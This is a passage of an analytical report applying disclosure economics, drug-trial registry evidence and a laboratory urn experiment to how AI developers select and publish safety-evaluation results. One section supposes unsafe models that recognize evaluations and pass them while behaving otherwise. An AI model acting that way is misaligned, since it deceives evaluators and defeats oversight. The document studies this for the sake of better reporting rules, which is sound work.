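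The exact condition concerns F, the cumulative distribution of the noise. Raising k always makes a single reported score more informative if −log F is logconcave, meaning that its logarithm is concave, and always makes it less informative if −log F is logconvex. The Gumbel distribution, F(ε) = exp(−exp(−ε)), is on the boundary. The noise in the best of k draws has the distribution F^k, which for the Gumbel equals F(ε − log k), the original curve moved to the right by log k. The reader can subtract log k, so the best of k draws is exactly as informative as a single draw.

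For reports with several scores, the 2018 version of Di Tillio and colleagues' paper gives a similar condition on f/F, the noise's density divided by its cumulative distribution function. Selection helps if this ratio is logconcave. It hurts if the ratio is logconvex and the noise has no upper limit.

Some kinds of noise meet neither condition, and then whether selection helps the reader depends on which mistake she mainly wants to avoid. In the 2017 version, a reader facing uniformly distributed noise does better with the higher of two scores if she mainly wants to avoid accepting bad models, and with a random score if she mainly wants to avoid rejecting good ones.

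Parts of AI reporting resemble each of these cases. Pass/fail tests and coarse risk ratings have a top value that many models reach, so the theorem about finitely many outcomes applies, and the visible results eventually become uninformative as more results are hidden. A developer that reruns one noisy benchmark and reports the best score is closer to the model with additive noise, at least while scores are well below 100%. But the benefit of selection in that model assumes the reader knows k. A reader who doesn't know k can't tell how much to subtract from the score, and that uncertainty acts as extra noise. In the Gumbel case, selection makes no difference to a reader who knows k, but it hurts one who doesn't.

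### Imitating a safe model's results

If readers are unsure how much evidence exists and the developer can show as much as it wants, the developer has to decide which results to drop. Gao finds that, with large data sets, a sender with bad news does best to drop observations until the rest look like the complete data of a sender with good news.

Suppose a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe model with probability 0.6. An unsafe model tested 150 times will pass about 90 times and fail about 60. If the developer deletes 50 of the failures, the remaining 90 passes and 10 failures match the expected result of testing a safe model 100 times, so the published results show no sign of tampering. Deleting the last 10 failures would not help the developer, because when results can only be passes or failures, sophisticated readers in this theoretical model judge by the number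 of passes. Gao notes that an outsider can't tell whether data is missing without some prior idea of how much the sender should have.

An unsafe developer that imitates a safe one has to publish a smaller data set than it collected. Here it needs to run 1.5 times as many tests as the safe developer. In general, the multiple is the largest ratio, across all possible outcomes, between an outcome's frequency in the better state and its frequency in the worse one. If readers know that nobody could have run more than 150 tests, a safe developer can prove that it is safe by publishing more than 100 complete results, because an unsafe developer would have needed more than 150 tests to assemble them.

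A safe developer with little data has no such option. It may publish everything and still face suspicion, because an unsafe developer with more data could have produced the same report. The same happens in the ten-evaluation example if developers can choose how many results to show. Assume again that three tests and ten tests are equally likely. Developers with eight or more passes out of ten now publish all ten results, while those with three to seven passes show three and pretend that there were no others. Three passes then justify a belief of only 0.44 that the developer is safe, below the reader's initial 0.5, because the best developers with ten tests no longer show only three passes. An honest developer that ran three tests and passed them all also gets 0.44, although its complete evidence would justify 0.77.

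In Gao's model, the outcome approaches full disclosure as readers become surer of how much data the sender has, and the sender discloses everything if readers know the exact amount. A credible count of evaluations would therefore help a lot in this model, even without the missing results. In the earlier case of private tests after a public one, a known limit could restore the developer's power to persuade, but there the developer could commit to an uninformative public test. Here the tests are fixed, and the developer chooses only which results to show.

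More detailed results also help, or at worst do no harm. Suppose reports separated clear passes from narrow ones, and that safe models pass 60% of tests clearly and 30% narrowly, while unsafe models pass 20% clearly and 40% narrowly. To imitate 100 results from a safe model, the developer of an unsafe one would need 60 clear passes, which would take about 300 tests, compared with 150 if reports gave only passes and fails.

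### Naive reading as correct arithmetic on a false assumption

A naive reader need not be careless. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* defines the difference between readers by what they condition on. Both use Bayes' rule, and if the developer shows a set of results I with values X, their beliefs are:

Naive: P(state | X)

Sophisticated: P(state | X, the rule chose I)

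The two beliefs are the same if the choice of I carries no information beyond the values shown, as when the developer picks three results at random. If the developer picks the best three, the naive reader doesn't take into account that the others were no better.

Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, make the same point about a reader who averages whatever she sees. She combines the displayed results X₁, X₂ and so on with a starting benchmark a₀:

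estimate = (η a₀ + Σ vᵢ Xᵢ) ÷ (η + Σ vᵢ)

Here η is the weight of the benchmark and vᵢ the prominence of each result. They prove that this rule gives exactly the best Bayesian estimate for a reader with three beliefs: that the truth is normally distributed around the benchmark, that each result is normally distributed around the truth with a precision proportional to its prominence, and that what appears on the page is independent of both the truth and the results. In a selected report the last belief is false, and a reader who holds it can do every calculation correctly and still trust the report too much.

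Sceptical readers push a developer towards printing everything, through unravelling, but naive readers who average the scores they see reverse that incentive. Any score below the current average pulls the average down, so the developer leaves it out. That raises the average, and more scores fall below it. If the benchmark carries little weight, the developer ends up showing only its very best scores. Naive readers who count passes respond differently but are just as easily misled. In the ten-evaluation example, one who sees only the seven passes will put the probability of safety at 0.94, when the full ten results justify 0.21.

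A second advocate with opposite interests can protect naive readers, who average the findings they see. In an example from Cao and Sun, a fifth of the available findings have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only the nines and the other shows only the fours. Both have the same number of slots, each reserved for a particular finding, and a slot stays empty if its finding is withheld. The first advocate therefore fills a fifth of its slots and the second fills four fifths, so a naive reader arrives at 5. If the advocates can instead shift the empty slots' prominence to the findings they show, the nines and fours get equal prominence and she arrives at 6.5. In a safety report the developer usually controls all the slots, so this protection would have to come from critics or outside testers with their own results.

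Selection can also help naive readers if the selector shares their aims. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting* tests this with data on about 1,500 homes. An algorithm that chose up to ten informative features for each home cut the reader's loss by more than half, compared with always showing the same features. But the paper also shows that, even with shared aims, a policy designed for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly for naive ones, who miss what the choice of features was meant to convey.

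Mistaken beliefs do not always lead to worse decisions, even when the selector wants something different from the reader. In the 2017 version of their paper, Di Tillio and colleagues consider a reader who sees the higher of two scores and believes it is a single random one. She accepts more bad models than she would with a random score, but also rejects fewer good ones. If the noise is symmetric and she was undecided to begin with, the two effects cancel exactly, and she does equally well with either score. This balance is easily lost, and in the ten-evaluation example, a naive reader who accepts at 0.75 and sees the best three of ten would accept about 99% of unsafe models.

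### When evaluations share a weakness

So far, we have assumed that test results are independent for a given type of model, safe or unsafe. Now suppose half of unsafe models recognize evaluations and behave well in them, passing 90% of the time like a safe model, while the other half pass 30% of the time. An unsafe model still has a 60% chance of passing any single test, but its results are now correlated.

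Three passes in three tests now raise the belief in safety to only 0.66, compared with 0.77 when the tests are independent. Ten passes in ten raise it to 0.67, compared with 0.98. More passes can't raise it above two thirds, because half of unsafe models would produce the same record. But the best three results of ten now justify 0.55 instead of 0.50, since an unsafe model that doesn't recognize tests will often fail to collect three passes. Correlation narrows the gap between honest and selected reports, mainly by making the honest ones less informative.

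The meaning of even bad-looking results can change. Seven passes out of ten justified a belief of 0.21 when the tests were independent. They now justify a belief of 0.63, because a model that passes 90% of the time is much more likely to produce that record than one that passes 30% of the time.

The 2018 version of Di Tillio and colleagues' paper contains a related result for numerical scores. Suppose every run of a benchmark shares some error, such as a flawed set of questions, and the developer reports the luckiest run. Under mild conditions on the shared error, whether this selection helps or hurts a sophisticated reader still depends only on how the luck is distributed. The shared error stays in the score whichever run the developer reports. A reader who knows the number of runs can correct for the luck, but would need a different kind of test to find the flaw in the questions.

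## How reporting rules change what is tested and reported

A regulator could require developers to explain how they chose the results they published, or to publish more results. Either rule would change both what readers see and which tests developers think are worth running. The arithmetic of the ten-evaluation example shows the effect on readers. Predicting the effect on developers requires economic models of firms and researchers, and the best record of such rules in practice comes from drug trials.

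### Five rules for the same ten results

The model that passed seven of ten evaluations has only a 0.21 probability of being safe, given its complete record. The report has room for three results unless the rule requires more, and readers who don't know how many tests were run think three and ten equally likely. The second and third columns show the probability each reader assigns to the model being safe.

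| Rule | Naive reader | Sophisticated reader | What the developer can still manipulate | What an auditor must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of results | 0.77 | 0.59 | Which tests to run, how many, and which results to show | That the three results are genuine |
| State the selection rule ("the best three") | 0.77 | 0.59 | Which tests to run, and how many | That the developer followed the rule, which means seeing the omitted results |
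| State the rule and the number of tests ("the best three of ten") | 0.77 | 0.50 | Which tests to run, and what counts as one test | The same, and that the list of tests is complete |
| Publish every result | 0.21 | 0.21 | Which tests to run, and which results to feature prominently | That the list of tests is complete |
| Publish three results at random | 0.77 in 29% of draws, otherwise 0.36 or less | The same as the naive reader | Which tests to run, and the draw itself | That the list is complete, and that the draw was random and happened once |

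Stating only the selection rule does not change the belief of a sophisticated reader who already assumed that the developer would show its best results. If she had thought the developer was equally likely to choose results at random, her belief would have started at 0.66, and the statement would have lowered it to 0.59.

A random sample protects both readers. Three random results from this model are all passes only 29% of the time. In just over half of draws, two of the three are passes, and both readers lower their estimate of the probability that the model is safe to 0.36. A random sample still contains less information than the full record. Suppose a sophisticated reader knows that every developer runs ten tests and that half of all models are safe. She accepts a model if she thinks the probability that it is safe is at least 0.5. She decides correctly 51% of the time if she sees the best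 three results, 76% if she sees a random three, and 88% if she sees all ten.

A developer that publishes every result still decides what to test. It could add five tests that every model passes. A sophisticated reader who knows this stays at 0.21, but one who gives every pass the same weight sees twelve passes and three failures and rises to 0.67. The added tests would also raise, from 29% to 48%, the chance that three randomly drawn results are all passes. With the original ten results, a developer that secretly made the draw three times would have a 64% chance of getting three passes at least once. An auditor could prevent such repeated draws by making the draw herself after the developer has fixed its list of results.

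The last three rules all require the auditor to know about every test. She can often check a published result by running the test again, but she can't discover an unreported test without access to the developer's records and some assurance that they are complete.

### Why compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

A developer that must publish every result can avoid publishing a bad one by not running the test. Matthews and Postlewaite studied this problem in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). In *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

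Compulsory disclosure can discourage testing even if testing is free. Suppose a developer earns 100 if customers are sure that its AI model is safe, 0 if they are sure that it is unsafe, and 80 if they think the chances are even, as they do at the start. A free test would settle the question. Under compulsory disclosure, a developer that tests earns 100 or 0, for an average of 50. A developer that doesn't test earns 80, because customers know it isn't hiding a result and still think the chances are even, so developers choose not to test.

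Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and customers can't see whether a test took place. If they still assumed that a silent developer hadn't tested, a developer could profit by testing secretly, since it would receive 100 if it published a good result and 80 if it hid a bad one. Customers therefore become suspicious of silence, and unravelling follows until every developer tests and only those with bad results stay silent. In this example, customers can infer every result under the voluntary rule but learn nothing under the compulsory one. Developers earn 80 under the compulsory rule and an average of 50 under the voluntary one, so they would have reason to lobby for the compulsory rule even though it sounds stricter.

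The outcome depends on how much developers can earn from customers who remain unsure. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, give the condition under which a firm that must report honestly will pay anything for a test:

π(q) < q π(1) + (1 − q) π(0)

Here π is the firm's profit and q is the public's probability that the product is good. In the example, the left side is 80 and the right side is 50, so the condition fails. If customers were warier and an untested model earned only 40, the condition would hold. But a test would then be worth only 10 to a developer that had to publish the result, compared with at least 30 to one that could hide a bad result. A developer whose test cost 20 would therefore run it only under the voluntary rule.

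Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse this case, in which testing is costly, for firms in general. If firms' information were fixed, consumers would be better off with mandatory disclosure. But firms acquire more information when they can withhold bad news, so voluntary disclosure can be better overall. This is true only if the extra good news is worth more than the bad news that firms conceal, and the extra testing does not cost too much. For AI models that could cause severe harm, the concealed bad news probably matters more, which favours mandatory disclosure.

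Polinsky and Shavell also find that the choice between the two rules makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Consumers don't need to know the risk, because the firm will compensate them and the price already reflects the risk. This result seems to apply poorly to AI risks whose harm could exceed what a developer can pay.

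The effect of compulsory disclosure also depends on what the developer knows before it tests. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reports earlier research in which compulsory disclosure gives the best possible outcome if the seller and buyer start with the same information, but not if the seller already knows more before investigating, as owners often do. AI developers usually know more at the start, because they have watched a model throughout training before they begin its formal evaluations.

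Strict auditing can reduce testing as well as concealment, because it makes developers who remain silent look better. Suppose half of all models are safe, 60% of developers run a conclusive test, and those with bad results stay silent. A silent developer's model then has a 0.29 chance of being safe. If auditors catch 80% of the developers hiding bad results, the chance rises to 0.43 for those still silent. Dahm and colleagues call this the confidence effect, and it makes not testing more attractive. In their model, the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting, and extra monitoring can do harm even if it costs nothing.

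Regulators could also make the tests compulsory, so that a developer can't avoid reporting bad results by not testing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a government able to regulate testing perfectly should also require disclosure, but they doubt that regulators know enough to regulate testing that well. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but don't require them to test with a heavier rider or to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a particular flame for 30 minutes, but not the toxicity of the smoke.

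A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps, because new abilities create new risks. Anthropic found elevated susceptibility to misuse in computer-use evaluations that were new in early 2026, and a list written a year earlier would probably have left them out. Requiring tests removes the incentive to avoid those on the list, but developers would still have the same incentive to avoid other tests, which are often ones that only they would think of.

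### Testing until a good result appears

If testing is private, the developer can also keep testing until it gets the results it wants. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models a sender who runs one test at a time, pays for each and shows only the favourable results. The receiver demands a certain number of these. After each failure, the sender becomes more pessimistic about reaching that number and may eventually give up. Favourable results are convincing in this model only because senders with bad products give up more often.

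Suppose safe and unsafe models are equally common, each test is right seven times in eight, and a regulator requires only one passing result. If approval is worth between 2 and 4.6 times the cost of a test, the developer stops after one failure, so a published pass justifies 88% confidence that the model is safe. If approval is worth between 4.6 and 7.1 times the cost, the developer tests once more after a failure, and a published pass justifies 81% confidence. If approval is worth eight times the cost or more, the developer keeps testing until the model passes. Safe and unsafe models then all pass eventually, so the regulator's confidence should remain at 50%.

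The same evidence can justify different beliefs depending on who presents it. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that a small group of environmentalists may be more persuasive than a big firm with identical evidence, because the firm could afford to keep looking for favorable evidence.

The regulator can respond by demanding more. In the middle case, where one pass justifies 81%, two passes justify 95%. But this works only if the report has room for enough results. If approval is worth U, a test costs c and gives the right answer with probability p, and the report can show at most N results, nothing the developer shows can persuade the regulator when

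U(1 − p) ≥ Nc

With three results and tests that are right seven times in eight, this happens once approval is worth 24 times the cost of a test. If tests are free, no number of passes is enough.

An automated AI benchmark costs very little to run compared with the value of releasing a leading model, so the theory, taken literally, implies that readers should give almost no weight to passes on benchmarks the developer ran privately. This overstates the problem, because the theory assumes that each new test is an independent chance to pass. A model that fails a benchmark badly will usually fail it again, so the developer would have to change the prompts, the tools or the model version to get a different result. Trials with human participants take longer and cost more, so developers have less scope to repeat them.

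Yet requiring public testing doesn't always benefit readers. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017), the sender can also design each test. Among equilibria that no other equilibrium would improve on for both sides, private testing persuades the receiver less often than public testing but gives her better information. The reason is probably similar to the one in Dai and colleagues' example, where suspicion of hidden tests forced the developer to offer a stricter public test.

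### Limits on the developer's discretion

A regulator can also decide which results count. Felgenhauer and Schulte argue that strict scientific standards do this when space is limited, because favourable evidence that meets them is harder to find and so more convincing. They also use this argument to explain why researchers distrust new methods, which give an author more ways to reach the desired answer.

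Fishman and Hagerty support limiting discretion over what a sender shows. In the ten-evaluation example, one such limit would be for the regulator to name three of the ten tests in advance and require their results. Her decisions would then be right 76% of the time, compared with 51% when the developer picks the best three, even though the number of published results is the same. But a developer who knows which three tests count can train its model to pass them. If the three were drawn at random after testing, the developer would have to prepare for all ten.

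*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) uses a simple model of a medical experiment to show that selection can also hurt the sender. A researcher treats one patient in each of two places and reports only the better outcome, while the evaluator wants to know the average effect across both. In each place, the treatment has a 50% chance of working. Each patient also has a 50% chance of being healthy without it. A patient scores one point for being healthy anyway and one point if the treatment works.

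If the researcher reports on one place chosen at random, a score of two implies an average effect of 0.75. If she reports the better of two places, the same score implies only 0.71. An evaluator who needs the effect to be at least 0.73 would accept a score of two from a random place, which occurs a quarter of the time, but would reject every score she selected. Selection then leaves both of them worse off, so the researcher would gain from a rule that prevented it. An evaluator with a lower threshold can benefit from selection, because a poor score is more informative when it is the better of two. The case for limiting researchers' discretion is therefore strongest when readers need a lot of convincing, as they should before they accept a claim that a dangerous model is safe.

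Limits on the form of a result may also matter. *Test Design* finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A planner could raise the standard for a pass, which would give buyers better information and reduce wasteful spending on testing. AI developers also choose many of their own tests and thresholds, and a rule that covered only which results they publish would leave those choices to them.

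Regulators can also run their own tests, and the design of those tests affects what developers disclose. Lichtig and Mass (2024), in *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, study a receiver (here, the regulator) who can run only a coarse test and announces it before the sender (the developer) decides whether to reveal its evidence. Suppose a developer privately knows that its model deserves a score of 50. If the regulator passes every model above 40, and readers assume that a silent developer with a pass has an average score of 60, the developer will stay silent. But suppose the pass mark could turn out higher, so that the developer has only an even chance of passing. If readers still assume 60 when a silent developer passes, and assume 20 when it fails, staying silent gives the developer an average score of 40, so it does better to disclose its 50.

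Lichtig and Mass prove that the best test in their model uses uncertain standards of this kind for middling cases. A regulator who ignored the sender's reaction would choose a fixed pass mark, which is more informative in itself but leads the sender to disclose less. Their model assumes that the sender can prove its exact quality, which AI developers can't do.

### What drug-trial registries have revealed

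Medicine has tried several of these rules. A trial registry is a list of trials that researchers enter before they know the results, and a results database holds what they found. Dahm and colleagues, citing their earlier work, say that in theory a registry lets outsiders see the decision to test, while a voluntary results database leads to unravelling, because a company with no results to report can prove that it has none.

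*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, with what medical journals published about those trials. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials the FDA judged negative or questionable, journals left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a form that, in the researchers' view, conveyed a positive result, and reported only three as not positive.

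In journals, 94% of published antidepressant trials appeared positive, whereas the FDA judged 51% of all the trials it reviewed to be positive. The drugs' apparent effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, although each drug still did better than a placebo. The comparison is unusually clean because it uses two sets of records for the same trials, but it can't show whether companies failed to submit the missing studies or journals rejected them. Listing every trial would not be enough to prevent misleading reporting, because a third of the unfavourable trials were published with a more favourable interpretation.

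*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined whether results changed once researchers had to register their trials in advance. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered these later trials in advance, which committed them to a main outcome. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on another cardiovascular measure, which researchers could have presented as the main finding if they had been free to choose it afterwards.

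We would expect this pattern if registration had prevented selective reporting, but other changes could also explain it. Ordinary care for heart disease improved over those decades, so new treatments had to beat a higher standard. Researchers may have tested the most promising treatments first, and other rules on conducting and reporting trials became stricter. Kaplan and Irvin found no change in how often trials used a placebo for comparison, and no link between industry co-sponsorship and positive results, so these two factors are less likely explanations. But registration began for all these trials at about the same time, which left no later, unregistered trials for comparison. A better study would compare otherwise similar trials that had to register starting at different times.

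Even a legal duty to report doesn't ensure that results appear. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results within a year of completion, with fines that Dahm and colleagues put at up to $10,000 a day. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due in 2018 and 2019. Sponsors reported 1,722 (40.9%) on time and 2,686 (63.8%) in total by the end of the study. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors outside the US government, and sponsors with many trials complied more often than those with few.

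These figures count late and missing reports but don't show how many were withheld deliberately. Some sponsors may have lacked the staff to report on time. Because the registry showed which trials were due to report, outsiders could count the missing results, which no reader of a developer's curated summary can do.

The most notorious cases involved trials that companies ran after a drug was on sale. Dai and colleagues mention Merck, which delayed releasing data from such trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. A company can't sell a drug without running trials first, so a duty to publish is unlikely to stop it from testing before approval. Later trials are more often optional, so a duty to publish could discourage them. None of the three studies of registries could detect this effect, because registries have no entries for trials that companies decided not to run.

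### Where AI evaluations differ from drug trials

A drug trial is hard to hide because it needs patients, doctors and an ethics committee, and usually lasts for months. A developer can run an AI evaluation in an afternoon on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. Medical journals also enforce trial registration, whereas AI developers publish their own safety reports without needing a journal's approval.

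A drug also keeps the same chemical formula from the trial to the pharmacy, whereas an AI developer may evaluate dozens of versions of a model during training and then release a different one. A useful AI registry would have to record the model version, the tools and the number of attempts. It would also need to define an evaluation, since staff constantly try prompts that nobody would call a formal test. If the definition were too narrow, a developer could explore informally and register only the tests it expected to pass. A broad definition would fill the registry with thousands of trivial entries.

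Publishing the questions in advance can also spoil an AI test, a problem that drug trials don't have. A registry could avoid this by recording a sealed description of each test, which the developer would show to an auditor and later to the public if that is safe.

AI developers have an advantage over drug companies because their computers can log every evaluation automatically. If an auditor could check that the log was complete, she could easily verify the number of tests, perhaps more reliably than medical regulators can. But the log would also capture informal tests, and if developers had to report them all, their staff might stop trying the odd prompts that turn up unexpected problems.

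## Laboratory experiments on readers of selected evidence

How much a disclosure rule helps depends on how many readers are naive, and that number can't be worked out from theory. Economists have measured how people read selected evidence by paying students to play simple games with coloured balls. In each game, a sender with something to gain chooses which genuine results a receiver sees, though none of the games involved AI reports.

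### The urn experiment

The most detailed of these experiments tests the model in which a sender has N results and can show at most K of them. Farina and colleagues recruited 414 students at Columbia University and New York University in 2023 and assigned each to be a sender or a receiver for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both urns held balls marked with letters, but the proportions of the letters differed between the urns.

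| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

The sender saw the colour of the urn and the letters on N balls that the computer had drawn from it. She could show the receiver up to K of these balls but couldn't change the letters. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more if the estimate was higher, whatever the urn's true colour. The receiver had a better chance of winning a prize if it was more accurate. If red stands for a safe model and the letters for evaluation results, the sender is in the position of a developer.

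The experiment had six versions. Senders could show one ball or three, chosen from a pool of exactly that many balls, or of 10 or 50. Each student played only one version, with a new partner every round, and everyone knew the limit and the pool size. After each round, both players saw the urn's colour and all the balls the sender had held. Farina and colleagues analysed the last 15 rounds, after players had had a chance to learn.

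If every sender shows her best balls, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the urn is red:

| What the receiver sees | Pool no larger than the limit | Pool of 10 | Pool of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A (limit of one) | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Three As (limit of three) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

A naive receiver would give the answer in the first column whatever the size of the pool. Taking weaker letters at face value is even more misleading. If the sender had only one ball, a B makes the red urn slightly more likely, with a probability of 0.56. But a sender with ten balls from a red urn almost always has an A to show, so a B from a pool of ten should lower the receiver's guess to about 0.01.

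### What senders chose to show

When senders had no more balls than they were allowed to show, they often withheld bad ones. They showed 66% of the permitted number when the limit was one and 63% when it was three. In theory, they should have shown at least 78% and 73%, respectively, because only a sender with a D loses nothing by not showing it.

With a pool of 10 or 50 balls, senders almost always had good ones to show, so they showed between 95% and 100% of the permitted number and chose them selectively. Farina and colleagues scored the letters from 4 for an A to 1 for a D, and counted a missing ball as a D. Showing balls at random would give an average of 2.5. Senders who could show one ball averaged about 3.6 with either of these larger pools. Those who could show three averaged 3.2 from a pool of 10 and 3.5 from a pool of 50. Across all versions, 56% of senders showed exactly their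 best balls in at least 80% of the rounds analysed.

A minority of senders avoided misleading the receiver. Farina and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort senders into three groups by how far their messages fell short of the best available in red rounds and in yellow rounds. When senders could show three balls from a pool of 50, 71% played much as the theory predicts. Another 17% were "deception-averse", showing their best balls when the urn was red but often poor ones when it was yellow. The remaining 11% followed no clear pattern. When the pool held 10 balls, the deception-averse group made up 9% of senders.

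Deception-averse senders earned about 51 points a round with the pool of 50, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best. At the experiment's exchange rate, their honesty cost them about 17 cents a round. Some people who write safety reports presumably feel the same reluctance to mislead. But far more money is at stake in a product launch, so the share of honest senders in the laboratory is a poor guide to the share among developers.

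### How far receivers adjusted

Receivers became more sceptical when they knew that the sender had more balls to choose from. After seeing a single A, they guessed 0.82 on average if the sender had only that ball, which is what Bayes' rule gives. The average guess fell to 0.64 if the sender had 50 balls, but the correct guess would have been 0.50 if every sender had shown her best ball.

Because some senders didn't, the correct guess in the laboratory was somewhat higher than 0.50. Farina and colleagues therefore compared receivers' guesses with how often each message really came from a red urn in that version of the game. The difference, which they call the response gap, directly measures over-trust and was positive in all six versions.

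| Pool | Average gap with a limit of one | Average gap with a limit of three |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than the limit | 6.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 10 | 11.7 points | 5.3 points |
| 50 | 10.0 points | 12.1 points |

The evidence of over-trust is weakest in the version with three balls from a pool of 10, where the gap is significant only at the 10% level. Ignoring selection also causes the smallest error after a good message in this version, because three As still justify a guess of 0.93.

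Average gaps partly depend on which messages receivers happened to see. To isolate the effect of the pool, Farina and colleagues ran regressions that held the average letter constant. They then ran the same regressions on the optimal guesses to show how much receivers should have adjusted.

| Change from the smallest pool | Fall in receivers' guesses | Fall in optimal guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One ball, pool of 10 | 19 points | 29 points |
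| One ball, pool of 50 | 17 points | 26 points |
| Three balls, pool of 10 | 25 points | 31 points |
| Three balls, pool of 50 | 28 points | 43 points |

Receivers made about two thirds to four fifths of the correction they should have made. When senders could show three balls, the optimal correction was 12 points larger for a pool of 50 than for a pool of 10, but receivers' correction was only 3 points larger. They seem to have responded more to the fact that senders chose which balls to show than to how many they chose from. If readers of safety reports do the same, learning that a developer ran 50 evaluations instead of 10 would change their beliefs less than it should.

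Receivers also responded too little to the letters. When senders could show one ball, each one-letter improvement raised receivers' guesses by 15 points, while the optimal guess rose by 19. Receivers therefore over-trusted weak messages the most. An example of this mistake is treating a B from a pool of ten as mildly good news, when it is very bad news that the sender found no A.

People in experiments may be cautious and keep their guesses too close to 50%. That could explain why receivers guessed too high after weak letters, but not why they guessed well above the correct answer after an A from a pool of 50, since the correct answer there was close to 50%.

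### Naive and sophisticated receivers

The experiment also compares selection with silence. When the pool was no larger than the limit and the sender showed nothing, receivers guessed 10 points too high with a limit of one and 15 points too high with a limit of three. When the sender filled every slot from a larger pool, they guessed 5 to 12 points too high. Farina and colleagues conclude that the two errors are similar in size but that selection does more harm overall because it happens more often. Receivers in the simplest version saw no ball in about a third of rounds, whereas nearly every message from a larger pool was selected.

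Both errors can arise if a fixed share of receivers are naive in every version of the game, and also conclude nothing from silence, while the rest are sophisticated.

The average guess after a single A from a pool of 50 gives a rough estimate of the share of receivers who were naive. A naive receiver would guess 0.82. If a sophisticated one guessed 0.50, an average of 0.64 would mean that about 44% were naive. If the correct guess was nearer 0.54, as the average gap of 10 points suggests, the share would be about 36%. Both estimates come from one message, but they are not far from the half-and-half split in the ten-evaluation example.

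The same average could arise if every receiver adjusted partially. The difference would matter to a developer whose customers need to be 75% sure before they buy, because 40% of them might buy in the first case and nobody would in the second.

### How much information got through

Farina and colleagues used the correlation between the urn's colour and receivers' guesses to measure how much receivers learned. They also calculated what this correlation would have been if receivers had responded perfectly to the messages they got. The theoretical values here are based on the balls that players actually drew, so they differ slightly from the model's general predictions.

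| Balls shown and pool | In theory | With perfect receivers | With actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| One of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| One of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Three of three | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Three of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Three of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Messages from a pool of 50 contained much more information than the theory predicts, because some senders chose not to mislead. Receivers failed to use a large part of that information. They couldn't tell an honest sender's three As from a selective sender's, and their own mistakes added noise.

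With a pool of 10, showing more balls helped receivers, as the theory predicts. The correlation rose from 0.26 with one ball to 0.62 with three. With a pool of 50, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.15. That fall was not statistically significant, so it isn't evidence that showing more balls does harm, but there was no sign that it helped. Even perfect receivers would have gained almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.39 instead of 0.38.

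Senders' messages were more informative when senders chose three balls from a pool of 10 than when they had only three (0.82 compared with 0.73), which also fits the theory. But the correlation with receivers' guesses rose only from 0.59 to 0.62, and the increase was not significant. A regulator who allowed selection because it could help sophisticated readers would therefore be relying on a benefit that these receivers mostly missed.

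Farina and colleagues also ran a second design, in which the state could have more than two values but each result could have only two. The two designs led to very similar conclusions where they were comparable.

### What the results imply for disclosure rules

Farina and colleagues use "mandatory disclosure" to mean that the sender must show exactly K balls. This is much weaker than publishing every result, because a sender with 50 balls would still choose which three to show. The rule would change little with a large pool, since senders already showed nearly as many balls as they were allowed. A rule that required AI developers to report a result under each of three headings, but let them choose which result, would probably have the same weakness.

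When the pool is no larger than the limit, mandatory disclosure reveals everything in it. But deception-averse senders sometimes withheld a good ball when the urn was yellow, and a perfect receiver could learn from the omission. Forcing these senders to show the ball would lower the correlation for perfect receivers by 0.02 with one ball and 0.04 with three.

Real receivers might still benefit because they interpret unselected results better than they interpret silence. Farina and colleagues simulated the rule for the one-ball version, using the behaviour they had observed. The correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers behaved as before, and rose to 0.34 if they interpreted the compulsory results correctly on average. No students played under the rule, so its effect on real receivers is an estimate.

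A regulator could instead require senders to show more results. Farina and colleagues say this always benefits receivers, both in their theory and in their experiment, but the results for the pool of 50 don't support the claim about the experiment. They also warn that requiring more results could reduce welfare if the limit exists because receivers have little attention to spare. In that case, they suggest a compressed format, like nutrition labels, which reduce a lot of data to a few statistics. For an AI report, this might be a line such as "passed 41 of 50 evaluations". Readers wouldn't know which nine the model failed, and an auditor would still have to verify the count.

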